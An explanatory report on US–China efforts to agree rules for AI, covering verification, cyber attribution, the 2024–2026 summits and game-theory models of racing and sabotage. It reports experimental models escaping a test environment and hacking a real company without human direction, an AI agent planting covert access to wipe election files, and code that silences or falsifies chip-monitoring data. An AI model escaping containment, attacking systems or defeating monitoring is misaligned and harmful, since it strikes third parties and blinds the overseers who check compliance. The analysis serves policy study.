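# Could states agree on common rules for AI and keep them through cyber conflict?

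## What is a shared rulebook for AI, and how could cyber conflict undo it?

A shared rulebook for AI is a set of rules on advanced AI that rival states accept, whether by treaty, political declaration or unwritten understanding. The states that matter most are the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems. In May 2026 the two governments said they would reopen official talks on AI safety, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). They also spy on each other's computer networks and prepare to disrupt them, and neither is likely to stop just because it has signed an agreement on AI. Any rulebook would therefore have to survive repeated cyber incidents, starting in its first year.

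The rules could cover what states do with AI or how anyone builds it. The standard example of a use rule is one that keeps AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) read the public statements of nuclear-armed states as showing a shared preference for keeping AI out of that decision.

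A development rule limits how anyone may build AI. Most proposals regulate compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the total used in training as a key determinant of what a model can do. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would therefore ban training runs above a set amount of compute and send inspectors to check the training code. One of its precedents is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A use rule is much less of a burden than a development rule, because a government can keep a human in charge of its missiles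 without holding back its AI industry, as a cap on training would.

States can also choose how firmly to commit themselves. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and treaties make up less than 7 percent of the country's international agreements since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). Political declarations create no legal duties. The State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises American diplomats to avoid "shall" and "agree" in such documents and to write "participants" instead of "parties", but says they may still carry "significant moral or political weight". States can also leave an understanding unwritten. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) gives the example of two states that leave each other's spy satellites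 alone because each expects the other to retaliate.

Governments often prefer informal agreements to treaties. *Why are some international agreements informal?* (2009) explains that informal agreements let them avoid a fight over ratification and a formal public pledge. But these agreements are less credible, because a nation stakes its reputation on keeping a treaty, while it is unclear how far it does so with an informal deal.

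### Reaching rules and keeping them

Fearon models cooperation between states in two linked phases. States first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, and then each is tempted to cheat on the deal they reach. Cheating is less attractive when states expect a long future together, because the cheat has more to lose from retaliation. But a long future also gives each state more reason to hold out for better terms, since it will have to live with them for decades. On this account, an AI rulebook that everyone expected to last could be the slowest to negotiate.

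No court or police force can make the United States and China keep an agreement, so any agreement between them has to be self-enforcing. This means that each side keeps the agreement because it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, describes how a party compares the gain from a violation with the future benefits it would lose once the other side found out and ended the deal.

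Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agreement is worth 1 unit a year to a state, the state expects it to last ten more years, and a secret breach would bring a one-time gain of 5. If the other side is certain to notice, cheating gains 5 and loses 10. If the chance of detection is only three in ten, the expected loss drops to 3, which is less than the gain. This is why states need verification, the means by which parties check that others keep the rules. The expected life of the agreement matters just as much. A state that expects it to collapse in four years, perhaps in a crisis over a hacked network, has only 4 to lose even if detection is certain, so it still gains by cheating now.

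Telser adds that the parties alone decide whether a violation occurred and whether it was deliberate or accidental. This can work when the evidence is a missile silo that satellites can photograph, but it works much less well when the evidence is a trace of malicious code on a server.

### Espionage, sabotage and planted access

A cyber operation uses computer networks to steal information (espionage) or to disrupt or damage systems (sabotage). The theft of personnel files from the US Office of Personnel Management, which came to light in 2015, was espionage. Stuxnet, malicious software that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme in 2009, was sabotage. Intruders can also break in and install a hidden way back for later use. Dubber and Lazar describe how an AI agent might do this on a state's orders to disrupt an election. The agent enters the electoral commission's network and secretly takes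 control of the server and backups that hold the voter registrations. It learns from stolen documents that the commission prints its paper rolls a week before the vote, so it wipes the files eight days before the vote.

States do all of this in peacetime, for somewhat different reasons. Espionage is worthwhile even when most attempts fail. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, point out that the personnel-files breach had to succeed only once, while a battlefield attack has to work on schedule and repeatedly. Sabotage lets a government hurt a rival without starting a war. The ability to threaten electricity, fuel or water also gives it leverage, which Dubber and Lazar regard as the main reason military hackers target them. The reason for planting access is mostly technical. Getting into a system and doing something to it are separate stages, so a government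 that wants to be able to switch off a rival's power grid in a war has to break in beforehand. It also has to keep the break-in secret, because a rival who learns of the weakness will repair it.

A defender who discovers such a foothold may struggle to tell what it is for, since access that lets an intruder copy files will often let them delete files too. The defender also has to find out whose foothold it is. Attribution means working out who carried out a cyber operation and on whose orders, and *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides it into three findings: which state's system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Establishing one of these does not establish the others. Code fingerprints and server records can tie an attack to a particular system, but they seldom show who gave the order.

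Attackers also use other people's machines. In one case from the spring of 2026, the intruder ran a mass theft of passwords from inside a victim's own cloud account, so the traffic came from legitimate addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Working out who is responsible takes time. The WannaCry ransomware attack, which locked up computers and demanded payment, spread around the world in May 2017. Britain and the United States publicly blamed North Korea in December, according to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026). Governments may know privately well before they say so, but seven months is a long time to sustain an agreement while an accusation is unresolved.

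### Four ways to damage an agreement

Cyber conflict creates many opportunities for false alarms, in which one party wrongly takes an incident for a violation by the other. Criminals working through rented servers in China might break into an American AI laboratory, and Washington might conclude that Beijing was stealing technology it had promised not to build. An attack could also hit the laboratory by accident. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computer systems, including some in English hospitals, and Chatham House describes much of the disruption as accidental. The obvious remedy is an incident channel, a standing line between governments for reporting and asking about dangerous AI or cyber events, but it helps only to the extent that the government asking can believe the answer.

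Sometimes a cyber operation itself breaks the rulebook. If the rules forbid states from using AI agents to attack power grids, then an AI-run attack on a grid is a violation, and the open questions are who did it and how serious it was. Theft is harder to classify. A state bound by a cap on training could steal a rival's finished model and gain the capability without doing any forbidden training. Whether that counted as cheating would depend on how the rules were drafted.

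The most serious violation of this kind would be a preventive attack to stop a rival from gaining a capability later. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a gap in AI capability could lead the weaker side to strike the stronger side's AI infrastructure, and that states have not made their red lines clear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which China threatens war unless the United States slows down, and the two then reach an agreement with most of the monitoring on the American side. If such an agreement began to fail, the fear that led to it would remain, and sabotaging a data centre would be a smaller step than going to war.

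Damage to the monitoring system is less dramatic and possibly worse. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that would rely on mechanisms in the hardware to verify that nobody was using chips for prohibited training, and those mechanisms would have to withstand tampering. If malicious code silenced them at one site or fed out false readings, the other party would see a gap in the data and could not tell whether the cause was a technical fault, a criminal attack or a cover-up. Even an intruder who only wanted to look around would leave the inspectors unsure which past readings to trust. The chance of detection would fall for everybody, and a state that fully intended to comply would have to wonder whether its partner was complying.

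An agreement can also lose political support at home while both governments are keeping it. Thirty-four of the hundred US senators are enough to block a treaty, and few would want to vote for one with China soon after Chinese hackers had stolen a hospital's records, even if the treaty did not cover attacks on hospitals. A non-binding declaration would not need that vote, but Congress could still demand to review it. The Congressional Research Service cites the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which required the president to submit any agreement on Iran's nuclear programme for review, whether or not it was binding. No government has yet had to defend an AI treaty after a major hack, so the size of this danger is a guess, but the small number of senators needed to block a treaty makes it plausible.

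One intrusion could do several of these things. Malicious code on the computers that relay chip readings would disable the monitoring and, if a rival government had planted it, would probably break the agreement too. Code planted by criminals would look much the same, and newspapers would report the intrusion before the forensic report was finished.

### What AI has changed

For most of the history of cyber conflict, human labour set the pace. Bahrami and colleagues argue that cyber operations have had modest military results because analysts can study only so many targets and operators can run only so many campaigns at once. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its cyberattacks on Ukrainian communications and energy were limited in scale, and Ukraine recovered quickly. Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI is now lifting this limit on labour. Several of them work for companies that sell AI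 security or build hacking agents, so it helps to compare their claim with what others have observed.

Attacks have become faster. Business Standard's *AI-powered cyberattacks are rising* cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that the average time intruders took to move from one machine to others in a network fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 29 minutes in 2025. On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a freely available tool whose AI agents carry out break-ins from plain-language instructions. Some of these break-ins went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*. International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that this figure describes the fastest cases, not the average.

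The FBI also warned that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill attack many organisations at once. CrowdStrike found a Chinese espionage group using it against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries, and iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that the group is known to have breached at least nine. So far, attempts have increased more than successes. Attempts also matter for a rulebook, because any that a defender notices could be a false alarm.

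The biggest change concerns who is behind an attack. In September 2026 Google's threat analysts had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that by November they had found attackers using AI to discover and exploit software flaws without human involvement. The evidence was an exposed server whose AI agents compared the code of web applications before and after a security update, inferred which flaw the update had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack on it. Somebody had set up the server and chosen its purpose, so a human was responsible in a general sense, but no human approved each break-in. The configuration file had comments in Russian and the victims appeared to be French websites, which hints at who built the system but doesn't show whether any government wanted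 it.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* raises the possibility that it will become impossible to attribute cyberattacks confidently, but Google's analysts say that current tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, though they expect the stealth to improve. Better forensics would not help with an attack that nobody ordered, and such attacks have already happened. In July 2026, experimental models left a test environment and hacked another firm with no human direction, according to *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* (Gold, 2026). If a Chinese or American model did the same to a network in the other country, its government could truthfully say that it had not ordered the attack, but the other government would have little way to check.

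## What have governments agreed so far?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents, which would presumably include a model breaking into foreign computers without being told to. This is one of a few agreements the two governments have made about AI. Some are in writing, but the most ambitious is public only because an American official described it on television. Governments can disagree in good faith about what they promised if they never wrote it down, which matters for any rules that have to survive accusations of cheating.

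### Geneva, Lima and nuclear weapons

In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and authorised their officials to discuss the dangers of AI. The officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and made almost no progress. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The former officials named in the article are all American. Chinese officials might well say it was odd to discuss joint restraint with a government that was already restricting China's supply of chips.

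Six months later, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed on one rule, which journalists have described in two ways. The Los Angeles Times calls it an accord to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, while The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* calls it an agreement that humans must stay in control of the decision to fire them. Command and control covers much more than that decision, including the satellites and radars that warn of an attack and the software that interprets their signals. The written summaries both governments published after the meeting used the narrower wording. Under that wording, a state could let AI judge whether missiles were on their way as long as a human decided whether to fire back, even if that human were a president with ten minutes to decide and only the machine's assessment to go on.

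Even so, both sides had put a rule about the use of AI in writing, which Sullivan called "a breaking of the seal". The rule came with no inspections and no further meetings. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found little interest. The Geneva meeting of May 2024 remained the two countries' last official dialogue on AI for more than two years (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

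### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Interest returned in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic built a model called Mythos and withheld it from the public so that hackers could not exploit it. According to the Los Angeles Times, people in industry and government regarded Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to get into government databases, banks and health systems. The newspaper reported that alarm in Washington and Beijing led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, told the newspaper that the model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". The danger had been hypothetical at the Geneva talks two years earlier, and seeing an American company build a working model probably did more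 to change minds in Beijing than any argument an American diplomat had made.

It is unclear exactly what the US and Chinese leaders agreed in May, because the two governments described it somewhat differently. During the visit, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television channel CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, written the week after the summit by analysts at CSIS, a Washington research institute, adds that Beijing gave no date for the dialogue and that the United States had issued no similar statement.

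The summit produced no rule on hacking either. Trump told reporters that he had raised the subject, that Xi had talked about American attacks on China, and that "what they do, we do too". The CSIS analysts considered this a surprising concession, since American intelligence agencies describe China as the most active cyber threat to the United States. The analysts also describe an earlier hacking campaign, Salt Typhoon, in which hackers linked to China broke into American telephone networks and may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American. In December 2025 the administration paused its plans for sanctions over the intrusions because officials feared for a trade deal struck a few weeks before. So a government that wants a deal badly enough can overlook a very large hack. But Salt Typhoon was espionage that shut nothing down, and it did not involve the subject of the deal.

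### What the two governments wrote in September

American and Chinese teams discussed AI again, alongside trade, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Bessent used those meetings to press for an incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

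The state visit ran from 23 to 25 September, and this time both governments published their results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists, under item seven, the establishment of an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is nearly identical on both points.

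The two texts differ even on what to call the technology. The White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Xinhua's list uses "AI" throughout, and Chinese officials have kept using it since. The difference is minor, but if the two governments can publish conflicting accounts of the name they agreed on, they will need to draft a definition of a serious incident far more carefully than they drafted either text.

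The September texts oblige the two governments to talk and to warn each other, but do not limit what either may build. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI to a country it led by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two governments also disagree about where any wider rules should come from. Two days after the lists appeared, Guo said that Beijing wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump has since said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

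According to Xinhua's list, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This may matter as much as the AI channel, because if malicious code turned up in a missile-warning network, generals would want to speak to other generals, and a line staffed by AI specialists would be of limited use to them. But the militaries have only agreed to reach an agreement, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as a single page with few details.

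### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Bessent's later announcement went much further. On 20 November he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). He also said that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted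 this among the trip's main achievements.

His sentences describe three different rules. A ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles makes a military decision with no human involved, so a rule about "any" military decision would forbid it. A rule about major actions would allow it, along with most drones. A rule about launching operations would be weaker still, because a general could order an offensive in person and leave every later choice of target to machines. None of the three rules defines "involved", and a human who presses a button every few seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in some sense.

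China's account is different again. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xi's proposal does not mention military decisions, and Xinhua does not report that Trump accepted it. The same report says the two sides agreed on an action plan for a stable relationship, so Xinhua was willing to report agreements. According to VOA, the American broadcaster, no written statement released after the talks included the military point.

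Trump gave Bessent some support at a press conference on 20 November, when he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). Xi may have said something in the room that Bessent heard as a commitment and Beijing regards as a general sentiment, or Beijing may have agreed and preferred to keep quiet about it. Either way, an American president who accused China of breaking this promise would have no Chinese text to cite.

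The same week, the United States on its own imposed a written, precise and enforceable restriction on AI. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. It requires licences for shipments of the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

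Compute largely determines what a developer can train, so the chip rule partly limits AI development, but it binds only one side, which never consented to it. The same dispute took over the Geneva talks in 2024. Bessent insists that military restraint has "nothing to do with competition", and he is partly right, because a government can keep humans in charge of its weapons regardless of who sells it chips. But the two issues are harder to separate when the same officials have to negotiate both. Still, Beijing did not call off the meeting over the chips, and Xi greeted Trump at the airport.

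It is unclear whether the new arrangements work yet. As of 17 November, the next round of the Dialogue had not yet taken place, and no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Xinhua's report on Shenzhen mentions neither the Dialogue nor the channel. In September, The Korea Times had suggested that the promised "next exchange" might be the presidents' own meeting. If so, the Dialogue has met only in that AI came up during their hour of conversation. The trade board that the same leaders created has moved faster. It held its first meeting on 13 November, which China's commerce ministry announced, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

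The channel also depends on reporting laws that neither country can take for granted. A government cannot warn a rival about an escaped model if the company that lost it has not reported the loss. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system that requires its big AI companies to report serious incidents.

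### Rules with more members

Other states have also been writing rules for AI, which have more signatures but less bearing on conflict between great powers. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts to publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting first scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can make rules, and the Assembly limited both to non-military matters. In February 2026, 117 states, including China, voted to approve the panel's members, and the United States voted against. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, judge that many of the international conversations on AI and security are still exploratory and focus more on terminology than on action.

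The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, has produced a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024 and obliges the states that ratify it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States signed on the first day but is not obliged to carry out the treaty unless it ratifies it. China and Russia took no part in the drafting. The convention excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, and these exceptions cover nearly all military hacking.

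States have dealt with military AI mostly through non-binding declarations. The United States launched one in 2023 on the responsible military use of AI, and more than fifty states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. A separate series of summits on military AI began in The Hague the same year with a general call to action that both the United States and China supported. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, the United States and about sixty states in all endorsed a more detailed text, which included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse it, but accepted a narrower version of the nuclear provision in Lima two months later. This suggests that China objected less to the rule than to the forum or the rest of the document. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states present signed, but the United States and China did not. The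 American refusal probably had more to do with the change of president than with the wording.

### Autonomous weapons

The longest negotiation is about autonomous weapons, which, once someone activates them, select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. It takes place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols already cover mines and blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a new rule.

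Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and their disputes suggest how hard it would be to write Bessent's sentence into a treaty. Bruun and colleagues describe a dispute over the word "lethal". China, Russia, Israel and the United States wanted to keep it in the description of these weapons, while most other states feared that it would create a loophole for machines that only injure people or damage objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to count only weapons that identify, select and engage a target. Most others replied that selecting already includes identifying, and that the extra word might exclude some systems. In 2025 many states supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which accepts that the control a weapon needs depends on where and how an army uses it. The United States accepted the phrase as useful guidance but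 denied that existing law requires such control.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. A group of experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not settled whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries favoured binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports.

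The conference settled for a compromise early on Saturday 21 November. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed negotiations a month earlier. Both have a point, because the experts have moved from working out the elements of an instrument to writing one, but every state that opposed a binding text can still block it in 2028.

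That Friday, an American minister praised an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions, while American diplomats were resisting talks on a binding rule about weapons that attack without human approval. These positions are compatible if Washington regards human involvement as a policy it has chosen and can change. A rival would have reason to doubt such a commitment, particularly since, according to Frudd, the Pentagon announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

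### How firm the commitments are

The table sorts governments' commitments by how precise, public and verifiable they are.

| Commitment | How public | How precise | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Dialogue on AI (September 2026) | In writing from both sides | Clear on timing, vague on topics | Yes, the meetings take place or they don't |
| US-China incident channel (September 2026) | In writing from both sides | No published threshold for an alert | Partly: a test call shows that the line works, but a missing warning is hard to spot |
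| Human control over nuclear use (November 2024) | In writing from both sides | Narrow and fairly clear | No |
| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Spoken, by American officials only | Three versions in one interview | No |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Published treaty | Broad principles, defence left out | Partly, through reports by member states |
| Military AI declarations (2023 to 2026) | Published, not binding | Mostly general | No |
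| Autonomous weapons instrument (due 2028) | Published mandate to draft it | Not yet written | Not yet |

The promises that are easiest to check take almost no effort to keep. Holding a meeting takes a few officials and a room. The nuclear promise concerns something far more important, but foreigners cannot inspect a country's launch procedures, so in Telser's terms the chance of detecting a violation is close to zero and the fear of losing the deal does little to prevent one. The promise may well last anyway, because no leader is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war. But if a government follows a rule it would have followed without any agreement, that is only weak evidence that it would follow a rule that hurt its interests.

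None of the commitments between the United States and China limits how either country may build AI or forbids it from hacking the other's networks. A cyberattack could therefore hardly violate these commitments, but it could still end them, because either government can punish the other by cancelling the next meeting. China did this in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

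## Would rival states gain enough from common rules to accept them?

Rules that slowed AI development would require far greater sacrifices from the United States and China than the promises they had exchanged by November 2026, and each government would have to decide whether the other's restraint was worth restraining itself. Strategists often describe this choice as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they cooperated than if both refused.

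Suppose, with invented numbers again, that two states each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back on advanced AI or race to build it. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, they spend heavily and neither gets ahead, so each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1, when they could have had 3 by both holding back. Exchanging promises beforehand doesn't change this, because each would still gain by breaking its promise.

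These numbers leave out the danger that hasty development could cause a catastrophe in both countries, such as a model that nobody can control. Suppose that if either side races, both have an expected loss of 3, such as a one-in-ten chance of losing 30.

| | No shared danger | Racing costs both sides 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, −3 for the other |
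| Both race | 1 each | −2 each |

A lone racer now gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by holding back too. A state that trusts its rival to hold back will therefore do the same. But a state that expects its rival to race will also race, because it faces the danger either way and −2 is better than −3. This is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so. If the expected loss were 5, the threshold would fall to 25 percent. If the expected loss were below 2, the prisoner's dilemma would remain.

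However, both governments have to believe in the danger. If Washington puts the expected loss from a race at 3 and Beijing puts it at 1, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington will race because it knows this. By the American account, the two sides differed in a somewhat similar way at the 2024 Geneva talks. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the common argument that "if we don't build it, then they will". Whether that argument holds depends mostly on how much each government expects to lose from a race.

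### The value of coming first

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, sets out a fuller version of this game. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the thinking that economies and armies need, and exactly one will get there first. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety. The winner receives A, and the loser, which adopts the technology later, receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is between zero and one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

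When both keep to the baseline, each can expect (A + B)/2. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Accelerating alone is therefore worthwhile when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by how much better it is to win than to lose. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 16. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than 16, and in a coordination game, where they could settle on restraint, if c is more than 16. Accelerating can add at most 50 percentage points to the chance of winning, so with these payoffs a shared cost above 40 would make restraint stable however much accelerating helped.

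Governments could narrow the gap between A and B by promising the loser access to the technology. Theft would narrow it too, because a country that expects to steal the winner's model has less to fear from losing. Espionage makes restraint easier in this one respect, though the leading country is unlikely to see that as a reason to sign.

Experts disagree about how large the gap between winning and losing the AI race would be. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state safely disarm a nuclear rival, because the attacker could not test such a strike in realistic conditions and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from networks. If so, the loser of the race could still deter an invasion. Karl Mueller replies in another chapter that stability depends on what leaders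 believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. In July 2026 Trump said that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period", according to *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026). A president who believes that will accept a lot of danger to win the race.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and the countries earn money from ordinary AI progress until it does. If each country fixes its pace at the start and the prize for racing exceeds the shared cost, restraint is stable only if keeping to the baseline pace earns a country more before AGI arrives than accelerating alone would. That seems unlikely in an industry where customers quickly switch to the newest model.

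Restraint is easier to sustain if each country can respond to what the other has done. Suppose both begin at the baseline and agree that if either accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. With the earlier prizes and a shared cost of 10, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. But over repeated rounds, if the money earned along the way is the same at either pace, the formula of Abraham and colleagues implies that restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 62.5 percent. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. If that takes two years and AGI might be one year away, the cheater could win before the other country reacted. A country that mistakes an accident for cheating could also trigger acceleration by both.

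The model assumes two identical countries that agree about the danger and control how fast their companies work. It also assumes that speed makes AI more dangerous. If it doesn't, c disappears, and so does the case for restraint. Abraham and colleagues list most of these limitations themselves. They also conclude that a shared fear of catastrophe would not be enough without verification, because in every version of their game a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too.

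### Sabotage as a way to compete

Countries can also compete by holding each other back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, models the United States and China in a series of games, starting with a one-round prisoner's dilemma. In that game, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each country's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other.

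A small change to the invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that each state gets 3 in peace. Sabotage takes 1 from the saboteur and 3 from the victim, but the saboteur also gains 2 because its rival has fallen behind. A lone saboteur ends up with 4 and its victim with 0. If both do it, each gets 1. This can happen even if neither state wants a catastrophe or even a war, as long as each cares about its relative position.

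Root then adds repeated rounds, the option of a pre-emptive strike and "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might bring. Each makes competition fiercer. Abraham and colleagues found that repetition could help restraint, and the difference probably comes from the sabotage, since a state that can cripple its rival has less reason to fear what the rival will do later. Root's game is the more worrying of the two for rules that have to last through cyber conflict, because both countries already break into each other's networks.

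Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding dangers that build up over time, such as criminals misusing AI, systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend, and the technology spreading to more actors. Even then, the cooperation Root has in mind is aimed at stopping that spread. This fits what Bessent said in May 2026 about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Two rivals can agree to keep a weapon from everyone else without giving up any of their own. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr wants the two countries to go further and rely on mutual restraint and resilience instead of threatening preventive war.

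### What inspectors would learn

Even if both governments wanted an agreement, they might fail to agree on how to check it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but that much access may also show inspectors where a country is weak. Their government might then do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal.

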